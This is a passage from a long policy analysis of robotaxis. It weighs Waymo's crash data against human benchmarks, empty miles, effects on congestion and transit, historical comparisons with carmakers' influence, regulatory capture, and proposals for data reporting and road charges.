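Much of the uncertainty arises because the preemption clause covers making and selling vehicles but doesn't mention operating them. A city could argue that its ban on driverless rides leaves a company free to build and sell its cars. The company could answer that it brings cars into interstate commerce by shipping them to a city for service, and that nobody would buy a robotaxi that couldn't legally drive. A court might accept either argument. The bill also doesn't define "congestion management." Congress could remove much of the doubt by adding a sentence that protects limits on fleet size and charges for street use.

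A stronger objection is that states could lose the power to keep out a vehicle as soon as its maker had developed a safety case, while NHTSA might not finish its own tests of driving skill until 2029. In the meantime, a company could put a vehicle on the road without any government first finding that its software drives safely. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal tests exist.

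The bill also protects only the authority cities already have. San Diego and Austin still could not refuse robotaxis. Places that can still refuse them, such as Washington, D.C., and perhaps Boston and Seattle, have the most to lose.

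## What robotaxis have done to safety, traffic and transit use

Officials in Washington, D.C., Boston and Seattle, who may still be able to refuse robotaxis, can look at the record of several years of service elsewhere. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Researchers have learned much from this service about crashes, less about traffic and very little about transit.

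### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo measures its crashes against a human benchmark, an estimate of how often people would have crashed while driving the same distance in the same places. The company's researchers build the comparison in four steps:

1. They take police reports of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and divide the number of vehicles in those crashes by the miles people drove there.
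2. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
3. For injury crashes, they add an allowance for the 32 percent that people never report to the police, according to a federal estimate.
4. They count Waymo's own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault.

The table shows the results through June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

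| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's safety advantage varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The gap was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected.

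Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues published an earlier version of this comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025 as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. Critics cited by Gizmodo object that Waymo employees co-wrote much of this research. Waymo replied that the papers had passed peer review and that researchers can use the raw data.

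The allowance for unreported crashes is the easiest assumption to check. Without it, the human benchmark for injury crashes would be

3.77 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.56

and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower.

### Independent checks on the crash figures

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 977 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They excluded cases that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes or involved a person driving. They then read the remaining 736 accounts and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 159 passed that test, even counting the doubtful ones. Waymo's cars accounted for 64 of these while driving themselves with no human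 driver aboard, over about 50 million miles:

64 ÷ 50 million miles ≈ 1.28 crashes per million miles

Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers on the same types of road in the same regions, who had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 60 and 75 percent. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

IIHS still depended on Waymo for the number of miles and on the companies' own descriptions of their crashes. Two of the three authors had also worked with Waymo employees on a checklist for studies like this one. But their method differs from Waymo's in ways that mostly made the human drivers look better. They added nothing for crashes that people fail to report, and they compared Waymo's San Francisco cars with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland. Their human injury rate for San Francisco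 was 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71. The choice of benchmark can therefore change the human rate fivefold. Even against the lower figure, Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is

1 − 0.67 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 47 percent lower

Some of the IIHS results are based on too few crashes to be reliable. Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, but it had only two crashes there. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was also slightly higher, based on three cases. Waymo's newer figures are more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark.

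Deaths are harder still to compare. Human drivers in the IIHS study had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so over Waymo's 50 million miles they would have had

0.022 × 50 ≈ 1.1

Waymo had none, but an average human driver would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can get hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had no passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from every company that files them with NHTSA. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28 percent caused an injury, compared with 66 percent for human drivers. For robotaxis with someone inside, the share was 44 percent. Jang calculated that empty cars explained about 42 percent of the gap, but they can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries. Having fewer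 people at risk is also arguably a real benefit.

Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car ahead. This fits Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or opened an airbag. Jang's data gave no sign that robotaxis brake too abruptly for the drivers behind them, which could have explained the pattern. Still, fault does not fully show how a robotaxi affects other drivers. In one of the 78 crashes, an SUV trying to get around a Waymo on a freeway hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, because police reports for human drivers do the same.

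In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper disputed the safety claims. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, he added that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis do prove safer. The IIHS study, published six months later, weakens his first point in Waymo's case, but it doesn't address whether cities have better options.

There is now solid evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average human driver on ordinary city streets. It doesn't cover freeways, which both comparisons leave out and where California stopped Waymo's driverless service in November 2026. It also doesn't cover other companies, because IIHS could find adequate mileage figures only for Waymo. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is "no common yardstick" for comparing safety claims.

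Crash studies also miss much of what city officials complain about. Streetsblog SF (2026) pointed out that the IIHS report did not cover robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. San Francisco's fire department counted cases of interference in 2023, but the city would need a similar count for taxis and private cars, and the miles each group drove, to compare robotaxis with human drivers.

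### Empty miles in California

Robotaxis drive without passengers while waiting for a request and on the way to a pickup. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analyzed Waymo's quarterly reports to California regulators from August 2023 to December 2025, which covered 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. Waymo's cars carried a passenger for about 54 percent of those miles.

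Waymo's share of miles driven with a passenger rose from 36 percent in the first month but leveled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. A larger fleet usually has a car closer to the next passenger, and the distance driven to each pickup fell. Miles driven while waiting for a request showed no clear trend. By the end of 2025, Waymo was driving about 2.8 empty miles per trip. The smaller Zoox service drove 56.7 percent of its miles empty in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*, a tracker of the California reports.

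Uber and Lyft drivers also drive empty for more than 40 percent of their miles, according to an estimate that Abdelhalim cites, so Waymo is probably only somewhat worse. Open Plans, a group that wants less space for cars, estimated that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15 percent more time driving empty than Uber's and Lyft's do. Streetsblog SF (2026), which shares a parent company with Open Plans, reported that Waymo disputed the group's findings.

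The total is still small. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* gives 3.9 million trip requests to Waymo in California in the last quarter of 2025, of which it fulfilled 95.5 percent. At about 6.3 miles a trip, including the empty ones, that is

3.9 million × 0.955 × 6.3 ÷ 92 days ≈ 255,000 miles a day

People drove about 154 million miles a day off the freeways in the San Francisco and Los Angeles regions in 2024, according to the federal figures that IIHS used. Waymo's cars therefore added the equivalent of less than 0.2 percent to that total, but their share must be much higher in the few busy districts where they are concentrated.

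No one has yet convincingly measured how robotaxis affect congestion. Cooper (2025), in *Approve the 2025 San Francisco Congestion Management Program*, a memo to the city's transportation authority, reported that speeds on main streets and freeways fell 4 to 6 percent between 2024 and 2025. Waymo grew quickly in that period, but other traffic may have grown too. The authority wrote in a report quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026) that it is "reasonable to expect" robotaxis to add to driving and congestion. This is a sensible prediction based on the city's experience with Uber and Lyft.

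### One trip, from a bus to a robotaxi

Suppose someone who usually takes the bus 3.5 miles to work takes a Waymo instead. The bus runs whether or not that person is on it, so the bus trip added nothing to traffic. The robotaxi adds

3.5 miles with the passenger + 2.8 empty miles = 6.3 vehicle miles

A ride's effect depends heavily on how the passenger would otherwise have traveled. The table assumes that an Uber or Lyft car is empty for 40 percent of its miles.

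| What the passenger would have done | Vehicle miles before | Vehicle miles by robotaxi | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken the bus | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Stayed home | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Driven | 3.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Taken an Uber or Lyft | 5.8 | 6.3 | 0.5 |

If many bus riders switched to robotaxis, the transit agency might cut service and run fewer bus miles. But Waymo carries an average of 1.4 passengers a trip, so 28 bus riders would need 20 robotaxis, which would drive 126 miles to replace 3.5 miles driven by one bus.

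Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit of each trip. For someone who would have driven, the robotaxi covers

6.3 ÷ 3.5 = 1.8

times the distance. If its injury crash rate per mile is 18 percent of a human driver's, its rate per trip is 1.8 × 18 ≈ 32 percent, or about 68 percent lower instead of 82. That is still a large improvement. Someone who leaves a bus gains much less, if anything, because buses are already far safer than cars, and the trip exposes other people on the street to 6.3 more miles of car traffic.

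### Households with a free chauffeur

Before many people could ride in automated cars, researchers simulated them by giving households a chauffeur. *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports on a three-week study of 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the middle week, each household had 60 hours of free chauffeur service, and the chauffeur could run errands alone. Miles driven rose by 83 percent, with more evening trips, more long trips and many miles with only the chauffeur in the car.

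Harb and other colleagues later repeated the experiment with 43 households around Sacramento. Miles driven rose by 60 percent, and more than half of the increase came from trips with no household member in the car. The households also made about 70 percent fewer transit trips.

Both samples are small, and people given a free driver for a week or so may use it heavily because it is new. The experiments also imitated a car that the household owned, whereas robotaxi passengers pay for each ride, which discourages extra trips. These percentages are therefore poor forecasts for Waymo, but better evidence of what could happen if companies sold automated cars to families. An increase in travel is plausible in both cases, since driving is a chore that keeps some people from traveling more.

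### Effects on transit use

The table of added miles shows why cities need to know what robotaxi passengers would otherwise have done, but there is little direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from research on ride-hailing. 48 Hills (2024) described a study that tracked 9,600 people in three California regions and found that more than half of their ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking, cycling or carpools, or would not have happened. Transit was the most common alternative.

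*Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), from the commercial data firm YipitData, compares email receipts from 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo with those of 9,493 who had not. The Waymo users took 11 percent more rideshare trips in total in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while their Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate as the other group's. Waymo rides therefore seem to have mostly added to other ride-hailing trips rather than replaced them. Some may have replaced bus or train trips, but the receipts can't show which. The 268 Waymo users were also unusually heavy users.

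Too few people use robotaxis for them to have changed regional transit ridership much so far. In a survey by the USC Schaeffer Center, 5 percent of Los Angeles residents had used one in the past year, while 28 percent had used ride-hailing with a driver. According to LAist, 91 percent of those surveyed drove or rode in private vehicles, so many robotaxi trips there probably replace car trips. An effect on transit would likely appear earlier in San Francisco, where more people use it.

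Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults nationwide in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. About 7 percent had ridden in an automated vehicle, and the share was 12.6 percent in the highest-income group and 3.4 percent in the lowest. Because bus riders in most cities have lower incomes than drivers, this suggests that robotaxis have not yet taken many riders from buses. Only 16 percent of adults would feel comfortable sharing an automated ride with strangers, which makes it harder for companies to put more people in each car.

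Robotaxis could also help transit by taking people to stations, or serve people who can't drive. No one has yet measured well how many passengers use them to reach a train or bus. Valley Metro, the Phoenix area's transit agency, worked with Waymo and Arizona State University to test rides for older people and people with disabilities. The Federal Transit Administration (2021) reported that participants felt safe and found the service more convenient. Waymo helped run the trial, but the finding is believable because these passengers' alternative is often a van they must book in advance.

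Batur and Pendyala found that only 1.1 percent of people aged 65 and over had ridden in an automated vehicle, compared with 12.8 percent of those aged 25 to 44. Older people may need more time to try the vehicles, or may live where there is no service. For now, robotaxis mostly serve people who already have other ways to travel.

### What cities can't find out

Most of the missing information exists, but the companies hold it.

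| What a city might want to know | What is public |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Reports to NHTSA, with parts of many descriptions blacked out |
| Miles driven | Waymo's figures by city; California's monthly totals |
| Where and when cars drive empty | Statewide monthly totals for California, without streets or hours |
| How often cars stall and for how long | Occasional disclosures |
| What passengers would otherwise have used | Almost nothing; a survey would have to ask them |

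What the public knows about robotaxi stoppages depends partly on what the companies choose to release. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo acknowledged that in January 2026 it had claimed its data on stoppages was confidential. It then released some of the data voluntarily but reserved the right to withhold such data in future. Companies have a fair reason to protect information that would show competitors where demand is highest, but that reason is much weaker for a list of places where their cars blocked the road.

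Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its miles each month by location, and whether a person was supervising the car. They found that reading crash descriptions one by one won't be practical as fleets grow. The national database in the SELF DRIVE Act would partly meet their request, but cities would still have to learn about most stalled cars from their own firefighters or from a state that required companies to report them.

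## Whether automated vehicle companies should set transport policy

Robotaxi companies hold most of the evidence that cities lack, which is one reason to give them a role in making policy. People who want to limit that role often cite motordom, the carmakers and allied businesses that changed American street rules in the 1920s. The strength of their objection depends on how closely the earlier cases resemble this one.

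### How the cases compare

The table shows which of the five channels of influence mattered most in each case and how easily a government could undo the result.

| Case | Main channels | Main opponents | Likely effect | Could a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street railways against jitneys, from 1915 | Lobbying; buying out rivals in New Jersey | Jitney drivers | Ended jitney service sooner and delayed buses | Yes, by repealing the restrictions |
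| Motordom and street rules, 1920s | Public opinion, funding experts, writing rules | Judges, some police and newspapers | Spread one set of rules and shifted blame to pedestrians | The laws, yes; habits, slowly |
| Auto Club and Traffic Commission in Los Angeles, 1920s and 1930s | Funding experts, lobbying | Owners of land along some routes | Gave voters a ready street plan | Rarely, once the city had widened a street |
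| GM and National City Lines, 1936 to 1955 | Owning the competitor | Rail supporters, federal prosecutors | Hastened the end of some streetcar lines | Rarely, because new track is expensive |
| Highway lobby, 1932 to 1956 | Lobbying, public opinion | Railroads; later, residents in the freeways' path | Helped reserve gasoline taxes for roads | The tax law, partly; the freeways, seldom |
| Uber and Lyft, 2012 to 2020 | Lobbying, public opinion, writing rules | Taxi companies, city councils, labor groups | Moved power from cities to states | Yes, but only the state or its voters could |
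| Robotaxi companies, since 2017 | Lobbying, public opinion, research by their own staff | Unions, taxi owners, some cities | Won access to more streets and an airport | Permits, within days; a federal law, with difficulty |

Governments have reversed laws more easily than construction. In 1973, Congress began to let cities spend gasoline taxes on transit, but it could not cheaply remove the freeways built under the 1956 highway act. Robotaxi companies have built no roads and closed no rail lines, so a government could still undo almost everything they have gained.

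Permits make robotaxis easier to regulate than cars were in the 1920s. A carmaker then needed no operating permit, and it lost control of a car once it had sold it. To limit speeds mechanically, Cincinnati would have had to fit a device to every car in the city. A robotaxi company operates its whole fleet, and every car runs the same software. *Regulating Robotaxis* (Smith and Wansley, 2026), a law review article, says that in a sense the cars all have the same driver. When California barred Waymo from freeways, one order covered all of the company's cars.

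In some ways robotaxi companies resemble the old street railways more than the carmakers. They charge by the ride, use public streets and need government permission. If that is the better comparison, cities have less reason to fear another campaign against jaywalkers than dependence on one private operator that might raise fares, cut service or fail. By late 2025 Waymo had 22 percent of the ride-hailing market for trips within San Francisco. Smith and Wansley expect a few companies to dominate, because a larger fleet wastes fewer miles between passengers and can spread the cost of its software over more rides.

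Charging by the ride also changes a company's incentives. GM earned its money by selling cars, no matter how long their owners sat in traffic. A robotaxi company loses money when its cars drive empty or sit in a jam, so it has some reason to want less congestion. But it also competes with the bus for each trip. Smith and Wansley note that companies could adapt their technology to sell automated cars to households, and doing so would change their incentives again. GM itself went back to selling cars after it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

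Robotaxi companies also face stronger opponents than motordom did. The committee behind Cincinnati's speed limit measure had one donor. In New York City, by contrast, the mayor, the taxi lobby and labor unions have kept Waymo out, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). The city let Waymo's eight-car test expire on March 31, 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to revive it (Zipper, 2026, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*). In Chicago, Waymo's cars were mapping the streets in November while a state bill on driverless cars was stalled and ride-hailing drivers warned of lost jobs (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

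### The argument from history

The argument against trusting these companies has five steps:

1. Car companies changed street rules and road funding to suit themselves.
2. The changes left many people with worse choices than they would otherwise have had.
3. The companies won support by promising a future that never arrived.
4. Companies developing automated vehicles have similar incentives and use similar methods.
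5. If they set the direction of transport policy, the public will therefore probably lose again.

There is good evidence that car companies changed the street ordinances of the 1920s and gasoline taxes, because the people involved openly explained what they wanted. The evidence is much weaker for the popular story that GM destroyed public transit, since most riders would have left even without National City Lines.

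The claim about worse choices is partly true. Americans bought cars eagerly before the government built good roads for them, and many gained freedom they valued. But people who could not drive lost service, and residents of some neighborhoods lost their homes. Peter Norton made a careful version of the claim in On the Media's radio program *The Self-Driving Car Sales Pitch*. He had no objection to people choosing between an automated vehicle, a bicycle and walking. But he expected that passengers who could work or sleep in a car would accept longer trips, that destinations would spread out, and that walking and transit would become less practical.

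In *Autonorama* (2021), Norton also argues that carmakers have repeatedly sold much the same future, starting with GM's Futurama exhibit in 1939. GM presented a second Futurama in 1964, and the industry promoted "smart highways" in the 1990s and self-driving cars after that. These visions promised an end to congestion or crashes, and later to pollution. The exhibits showed a future "about twenty years hence," Norton wrote, as quoted in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Review of Peter Norton's Autonorama*. That was close enough to interest buyers and far enough away that they would not soon feel cheated.

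Norton argues that no single year of road building could noticeably improve traffic, so motordom needed a distant goal to get drivers to put up with present delays. In a passage quoted in Resilience's *Zero crashes, zero congestion, zero emissions* (2021), he wrote that "the promise of future perfection can buy tolerance of present affliction." He also argues that carmakers never meant to reach this future, since people who were still dissatisfied would keep buying cars and voting for roads.

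Some of the forecasts gave dates. The table takes the second and third from Lewyn (2021), in *Book Review*.

| Forecast | Made in | Due by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM's Futurama: fast highways with electronically controlled cars | 1939 | 1960 | Highways came, but people still drove and traffic still jammed |
| Chamber of Commerce film: no driver needed on the highway | 1955 | 1975 | People still drove |
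| James Constantino, a lobbyist for "intelligent" vehicles: drivers perhaps unnecessary on highways | 1992 | 2022 | Waymo had run a public driverless service around Phoenix since 2020 |

The forecasts were for 21, 20 and 30 years ahead, so "about twenty" fairly describes the first two. The third was nearly right, although Constantino had highways in mind and robotaxis began on ordinary streets. Norton's argument that the technology would always remain years away has therefore failed. He also doubted that software would learn to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, or that anyone would want to ride in a car cautious enough to be safe. But by early 2026 Waymo was providing more than 400,000 trips a week, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

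His claim about motives also fits some companies badly. Alphabet does not sell cars, so it does not need unhappy drivers to buy new ones. GM spent billions on Cruise, which suggests it did intend to reach the future it promoted.

The promises about traffic have held up much worse. A robotaxi takes up about as much road as any other car, and Waymo's robotaxis drive nearly half their miles empty. No one has shown that robotaxis reduce congestion. The reviewer at I'd Rather Be Writing mostly agrees with Norton but thinks his book pays too much attention to congestion when carmakers now mainly promote safety. This criticism is reasonable, since the companies have better evidence for safety than for their other promises.

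Norton has since made an argument that holds even if the technology works. In *A warning to Canada* (2026), he accepts that robotaxis can get some people through a city faster where transit is slow, but he calls them a symptom of neglected transit. His example is a Toronto man who races the city's streetcars on foot and has never lost. A company that sells faster rides benefits when the streetcar stays slow. Motordom had a similar advantage, and Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars* (2023) describes how the car and oil industries exploited "understandable frustrations" with the private transit companies of the time.

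The companies also use some of the same methods, including lobbying, publishing their own research and asking the public to pressure officials. After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, one promoter of automated vehicles said that pedestrians needed to follow the rules and defer to cars more, according to Norton's radio interview. The Automobile Club of Southern California asked for much the same in 1925. But there is little sign that robotaxi companies have campaigned for new limits on walking, and they can't yet operate without government approval.

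History is a good reason to expect companies to give advice that favors the kind of travel they sell. But it is weak evidence that automated vehicles will leave the public worse off, because much of motordom's success depended on conditions that have changed.

### The case for letting companies lead

A robotaxi company knows more about its vehicles than any regulator. Its engineers can study every crash, stall and near miss, then correct the whole fleet. Officials usually learn of a problem later and in less detail, and if they write detailed rules for machines they don't understand, they may require the wrong solution. Smith and Wansley report that NHTSA decided years ago to regulate automated driving mainly through recalls because the technology was changing so fast. The agency was also slow to decide requests for exemptions from old vehicle standards, and some companies withdrew their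 requests after long waits.

Delay may also cost lives. Smith and Wansley put the national rate at about 1.33 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Suppose robotaxis replaced 100 billion miles a year that people would have driven. Those drivers would have had

100 billion ÷ 100 million × 1.33 = 1,330 fatal crashes

Because of empty miles, robotaxis would drive about 1.8 times as far, or 180 billion miles. If their rate of fatal crashes per mile were 80 percent lower, they would have

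180 billion ÷ 100 million × 1.33 × 0.2 ≈ 480

and would prevent about 850 fatal crashes a year. If their rate were only 50 percent lower, they would have about 1,200 and prevent about 130. Nobody knows the true figure yet. On these assumptions, a year's delay in reaching that scale would mean between 130 and 850 more fatal crashes.

The fleet is still tiny. Waymo, Tesla and Zoox had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis between them, compared with 285 million registered vehicles, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. That is

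4,000 ÷ 285 million ≈ 0.0014 percent

Robotaxis therefore save few lives now, but delays could postpone the time when they save many. Moving too fast could also postpone it, as Cruise's collapse after one badly handled crash suggests.

Conflicting local rules add to the delay. In every new city, a company has to map the streets, find places to charge and clean its cars, and arrange enough staff to assist the cars remotely. If each city also wrote its own technical rules, the largest company could most easily afford to comply. Uniform rules might therefore help smaller rivals and protect passengers from a monopoly.

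Supporters can also point out that elected officials have done little with the remedies they already had. Governments have long known that automatic enforcement of traffic laws, higher insurance minimums and realistic parking prices would reduce the harm from cars. But about 92 percent of American households have a vehicle, and few politicians want to charge them more. Companies that want to replace human drivers may reduce that harm in ways that democratic politics has not.

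### Conflicts of interest and regulatory capture

These are good reasons to listen to the companies and avoid needless delay, but weaker reasons to let them decide what streets are for. An engineer who knows how a robotaxi will behave next to a bus lane has no special knowledge of whether the city should have that lane, and the engineer's employer may gain if buses stay slow. Jeffrey Tumlin, then the departing head of San Francisco's transportation agency, said robotaxis were great for "the privileged" but created problems for the efficiency of the whole system, according to The Autopian. His agency ran the buses, so he had an interest too, but the agency was also responsible for everyone else on the street.

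Companies have sometimes hidden evidence about their own products. GM concealed a defective ignition switch for ten years, and at least 124 people died, according to a report cited in *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022). Cruise employees failed to tell officials that one of the company's cars had dragged a woman. A company that cares about safety can still have strong reasons to keep quiet about a particular failure.

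The best-known theory of how companies come to control the officials who oversee them is the economist George Stigler's. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually seek regulation for their own benefit, because a government can give them subsidies, keep out rivals or hold up prices. A few companies with a lot to gain will organize, but the many people who each lose a little usually won't. If a rule takes $5 a year from each of a million residents and gives it to one company, the company gains $5 million a year and could sensibly spend $1 million of it to keep the rule, but no resident would spend more than $5 a year to fight it.

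Stigler tested his theory partly on trucks. In the early 1930s, states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks were less of a threat to railroads.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars often claimed capture on too little evidence. They wanted evidence that policy had moved away from a plausible account of the public interest and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry had intended this and done enough to bring it about. Their book also distinguishes capture that keeps out rivals, which was Stigler's main concern, from capture that weakens rules, which is the greater danger with automated vehicles.

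By this standard, the evidence that robotaxi companies have captured California's regulators is weak, since the state stopped both Cruise's driverless service and Waymo's freeway rides. Uber helped write state laws, which is closer to capture, though many passengers wanted the service and might have accepted the same laws.

A government competing for an industry may adopt weak rules even without lobbying. Taeihagh and Lim (2018), in *Governing autonomous vehicles*, reviewed policy in several countries and found that governments had mostly avoided strict measures to promote the technology. Britain, for example, published a testing code with no legal force, partly to attract investment and skilled jobs.

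Another objection is that residents can vote out a mayor who gives buses too little space, but not Waymo's managers. This lack of accountability is a strong argument against letting a company choose the goals. It doesn't show that cities should choose them instead of states, since voters elect state legislators too.

Some decisions would also be hard to reverse. In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology: early on, a government can easily change how the technology develops but can't foresee its effects, and once the effects are clear, too many people depend on it for change to be easy. Smith and Wansley think robotaxis are still at the early stage and that the chance to regulate them will shrink as they become popular. Speakers at a New York seminar also thought there was still time, according to Streetsblog New York City's *A Solution, But To What Problem?*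 (2026).

The danger would be greatest if bus routes closed and families sold their cars. A profit-maximizing company will probably own fewer cars than a city needs at rush hour, and far fewer than it would need in an evacuation. Smith and Wansley would therefore require companies to keep enough vehicles for emergencies. They would also require transparent fares that are the same for every rider.

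### What governments, unions and taxi owners got wrong

Public control has a poor record too. Government engineers, not carmakers, routed freeways through the middle of cities, and elected officials approved the routes. City councils wrote the parking requirements that pushed buildings apart. Anyone who argues that governments should decide because companies are selfish has to explain why governments did so much damage themselves.

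Carmakers had spent decades promoting roads, which is part of the explanation but does not excuse the engineers. The freeway revolts still stopped some roads because people outside the highway agencies had votes and legal rights. Public control works better when it includes those protections, and a private company would offer fewer of them.

Unions and taxi owners can capture rules as well. Stigler's theory applies to any small group with a lot at stake, and street railways used their influence against the jitneys long before he wrote. An ordinance that requires a human monitor in every driverless car removes much of the reason to automate. The Minneapolis council had advanced such a rule for ride-hailing vehicles by October 2026, although the mayor criticized it and could have vetoed it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). If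 driverless cars prove much safer, such a rule would protect jobs but leave passengers and pedestrians less safe.

Opponents' interests don't make their evidence false. The *Robotaxi Open Letter*, from a drivers' union, lists cars that trapped passengers, entered lanes of oncoming traffic and drove into floodwater. A regulator should investigate each complaint regardless of who sent it. Losing a job is also a harm, and NPR (2023) reports that people worried about it more than a century ago, when Teamsters members still drove horses. But governments could support displaced drivers through retraining or payments, which would cost passengers less than keeping a driver in every car.

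### Who should do what

"Setting policy" covers several tasks, and companies are much better suited to some than to others.

| Task | Who should lead | Companies' part |
|---|---|---|
| Designing vehicles | Companies | Choose the hardware and software |
| Supplying evidence | Companies and independent researchers | Report complete data, including failures |
| Drafting rules | Public agencies | Comment, and propose text under their own names |
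| Choosing goals | Elected officials and voters | Argue their case in public, like anyone else |

Even the design of an automated vehicle involves public choices. Its sensors can briefly disagree about whether a pedestrian is ahead. The software can wait until they agree, which makes its decision more accurate but later, or act at once and risk being wrong. Cooper and Levy argue that this balance between speed and accuracy affects public values such as safety, so regulators should be able to examine it. The government could sensibly set the acceptable level of risk and leave the company to work out how to meet it.

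Companies' role in drafting laws needs the most care, because they often understand the subject best and have the most to gain. In the 1920s, railways, insurers and officials could object to motordom's drafts, but Uber sent its drafts directly to legislators. A company's draft does less harm when the public can see who wrote it and its opponents have time to propose changes.

Each goal also has to be set by the right level of government. National rules make sense for brakes and software, which work the same way everywhere. A city is better placed to decide how to divide the space on a particular street, since its residents live with the result. But a city could use that power to protect its taxi owners. A state could reduce this risk by requiring cities that limit or charge hired cars to apply the same terms whether or not a person is driving.

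### Compulsory data and independent tests

Cities can't make good choices if companies control what information cities get. NACTO, an association of city transportation officials, says in *New practitioners’ paper aims to help cities* that officials have "few—if any—tools" to align robotaxi companies' work with city goals. It gives the example of a traffic signal engineer who can't clear stopped robotaxis from intersections during a power outage.

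NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, originally within a day for serious ones. A better system would also require them to report stalls, blocked emergency vehicles and miles driven empty, by street and hour. This would cost companies little because their cars already record most of the data. The main risk is to passengers' privacy, since a detailed trip record can reveal where someone lives or which clinic they visit. Cities could avoid most of that risk by asking for totals by street instead of individual trips. Regulators would also need to audit the reports, since a company could otherwise leave out its worst failures, as Cruise did.

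Independent tests would address a different problem, which is that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. European regulators check new models before companies can sell them. Since 2017, Singapore has required automated vehicles to pass a safety assessment before testing on roads, according to Taeihagh and Lim. Such tests can catch a car that handles ordinary situations badly, but they are less useful for rare problems, such as construction zones that no one thought to include.

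A single test before launch would not be enough. A regulator could let a company expand in stages, with outside experts reviewing its crashes and stalls before each stage. This would delay a safe company somewhat, but it would limit how many people an unsafe company could hurt. California's permits already work partly this way, although the state relies heavily on information from the companies.

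### Charges for roads and curbs

Smith and Wansley propose considering a tax on vehicle miles traveled and higher charges in congested places. Fleets would be easier to charge than millions of individual drivers, and their owners have fewer votes. Suppose a city charged 30 cents a mile in a busy district. A typical Waymo trip with 3.5 miles carrying a passenger and 2.8 empty miles would cost the company

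(3.5 + 2.8) × $0.30 = $1.89

If the company cut the empty miles to 1.5, the charge would fall to $1.50. The company would have a reason to reduce empty driving, and the city would not have to tell it how.

A serious drawback of charging only robotaxis is that people could avoid the charge by driving private cars, which also take up road space and may be more likely to crash. At the same rate, the driver of a private car should pay $1.05 for the 3.5 miles. Charging everyone is fairer and would reduce traffic more, but it is much harder to pass into law. New York City began charging most drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in 2025, so it is possible. According to Resilience, Norton argues that carmakers never embraced such charges because they don't encourage people to buy cars. Robotaxi companies might be more willing, since faster streets would let each car carry more passengers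 a day.

Curb charges would be simpler. A city could charge robotaxis for stopping at the curb and spend the money on bus stops or crossings. San Francisco's airport has already shown that an owner can set conditions for access. In many states, though, the legislature would first have to give cities the power to charge these companies.

### Transit agencies as customers

Public agencies could also buy robotaxi rides for their passengers. Smith and Wansley suggest using robotaxis in place of poorly used bus routes and spending the savings on busy ones. Suppose a bus costs $150 an hour to run and a robotaxi ride costs $15. The costs are equal at

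$150 ÷ $15 = 10 passengers an hour

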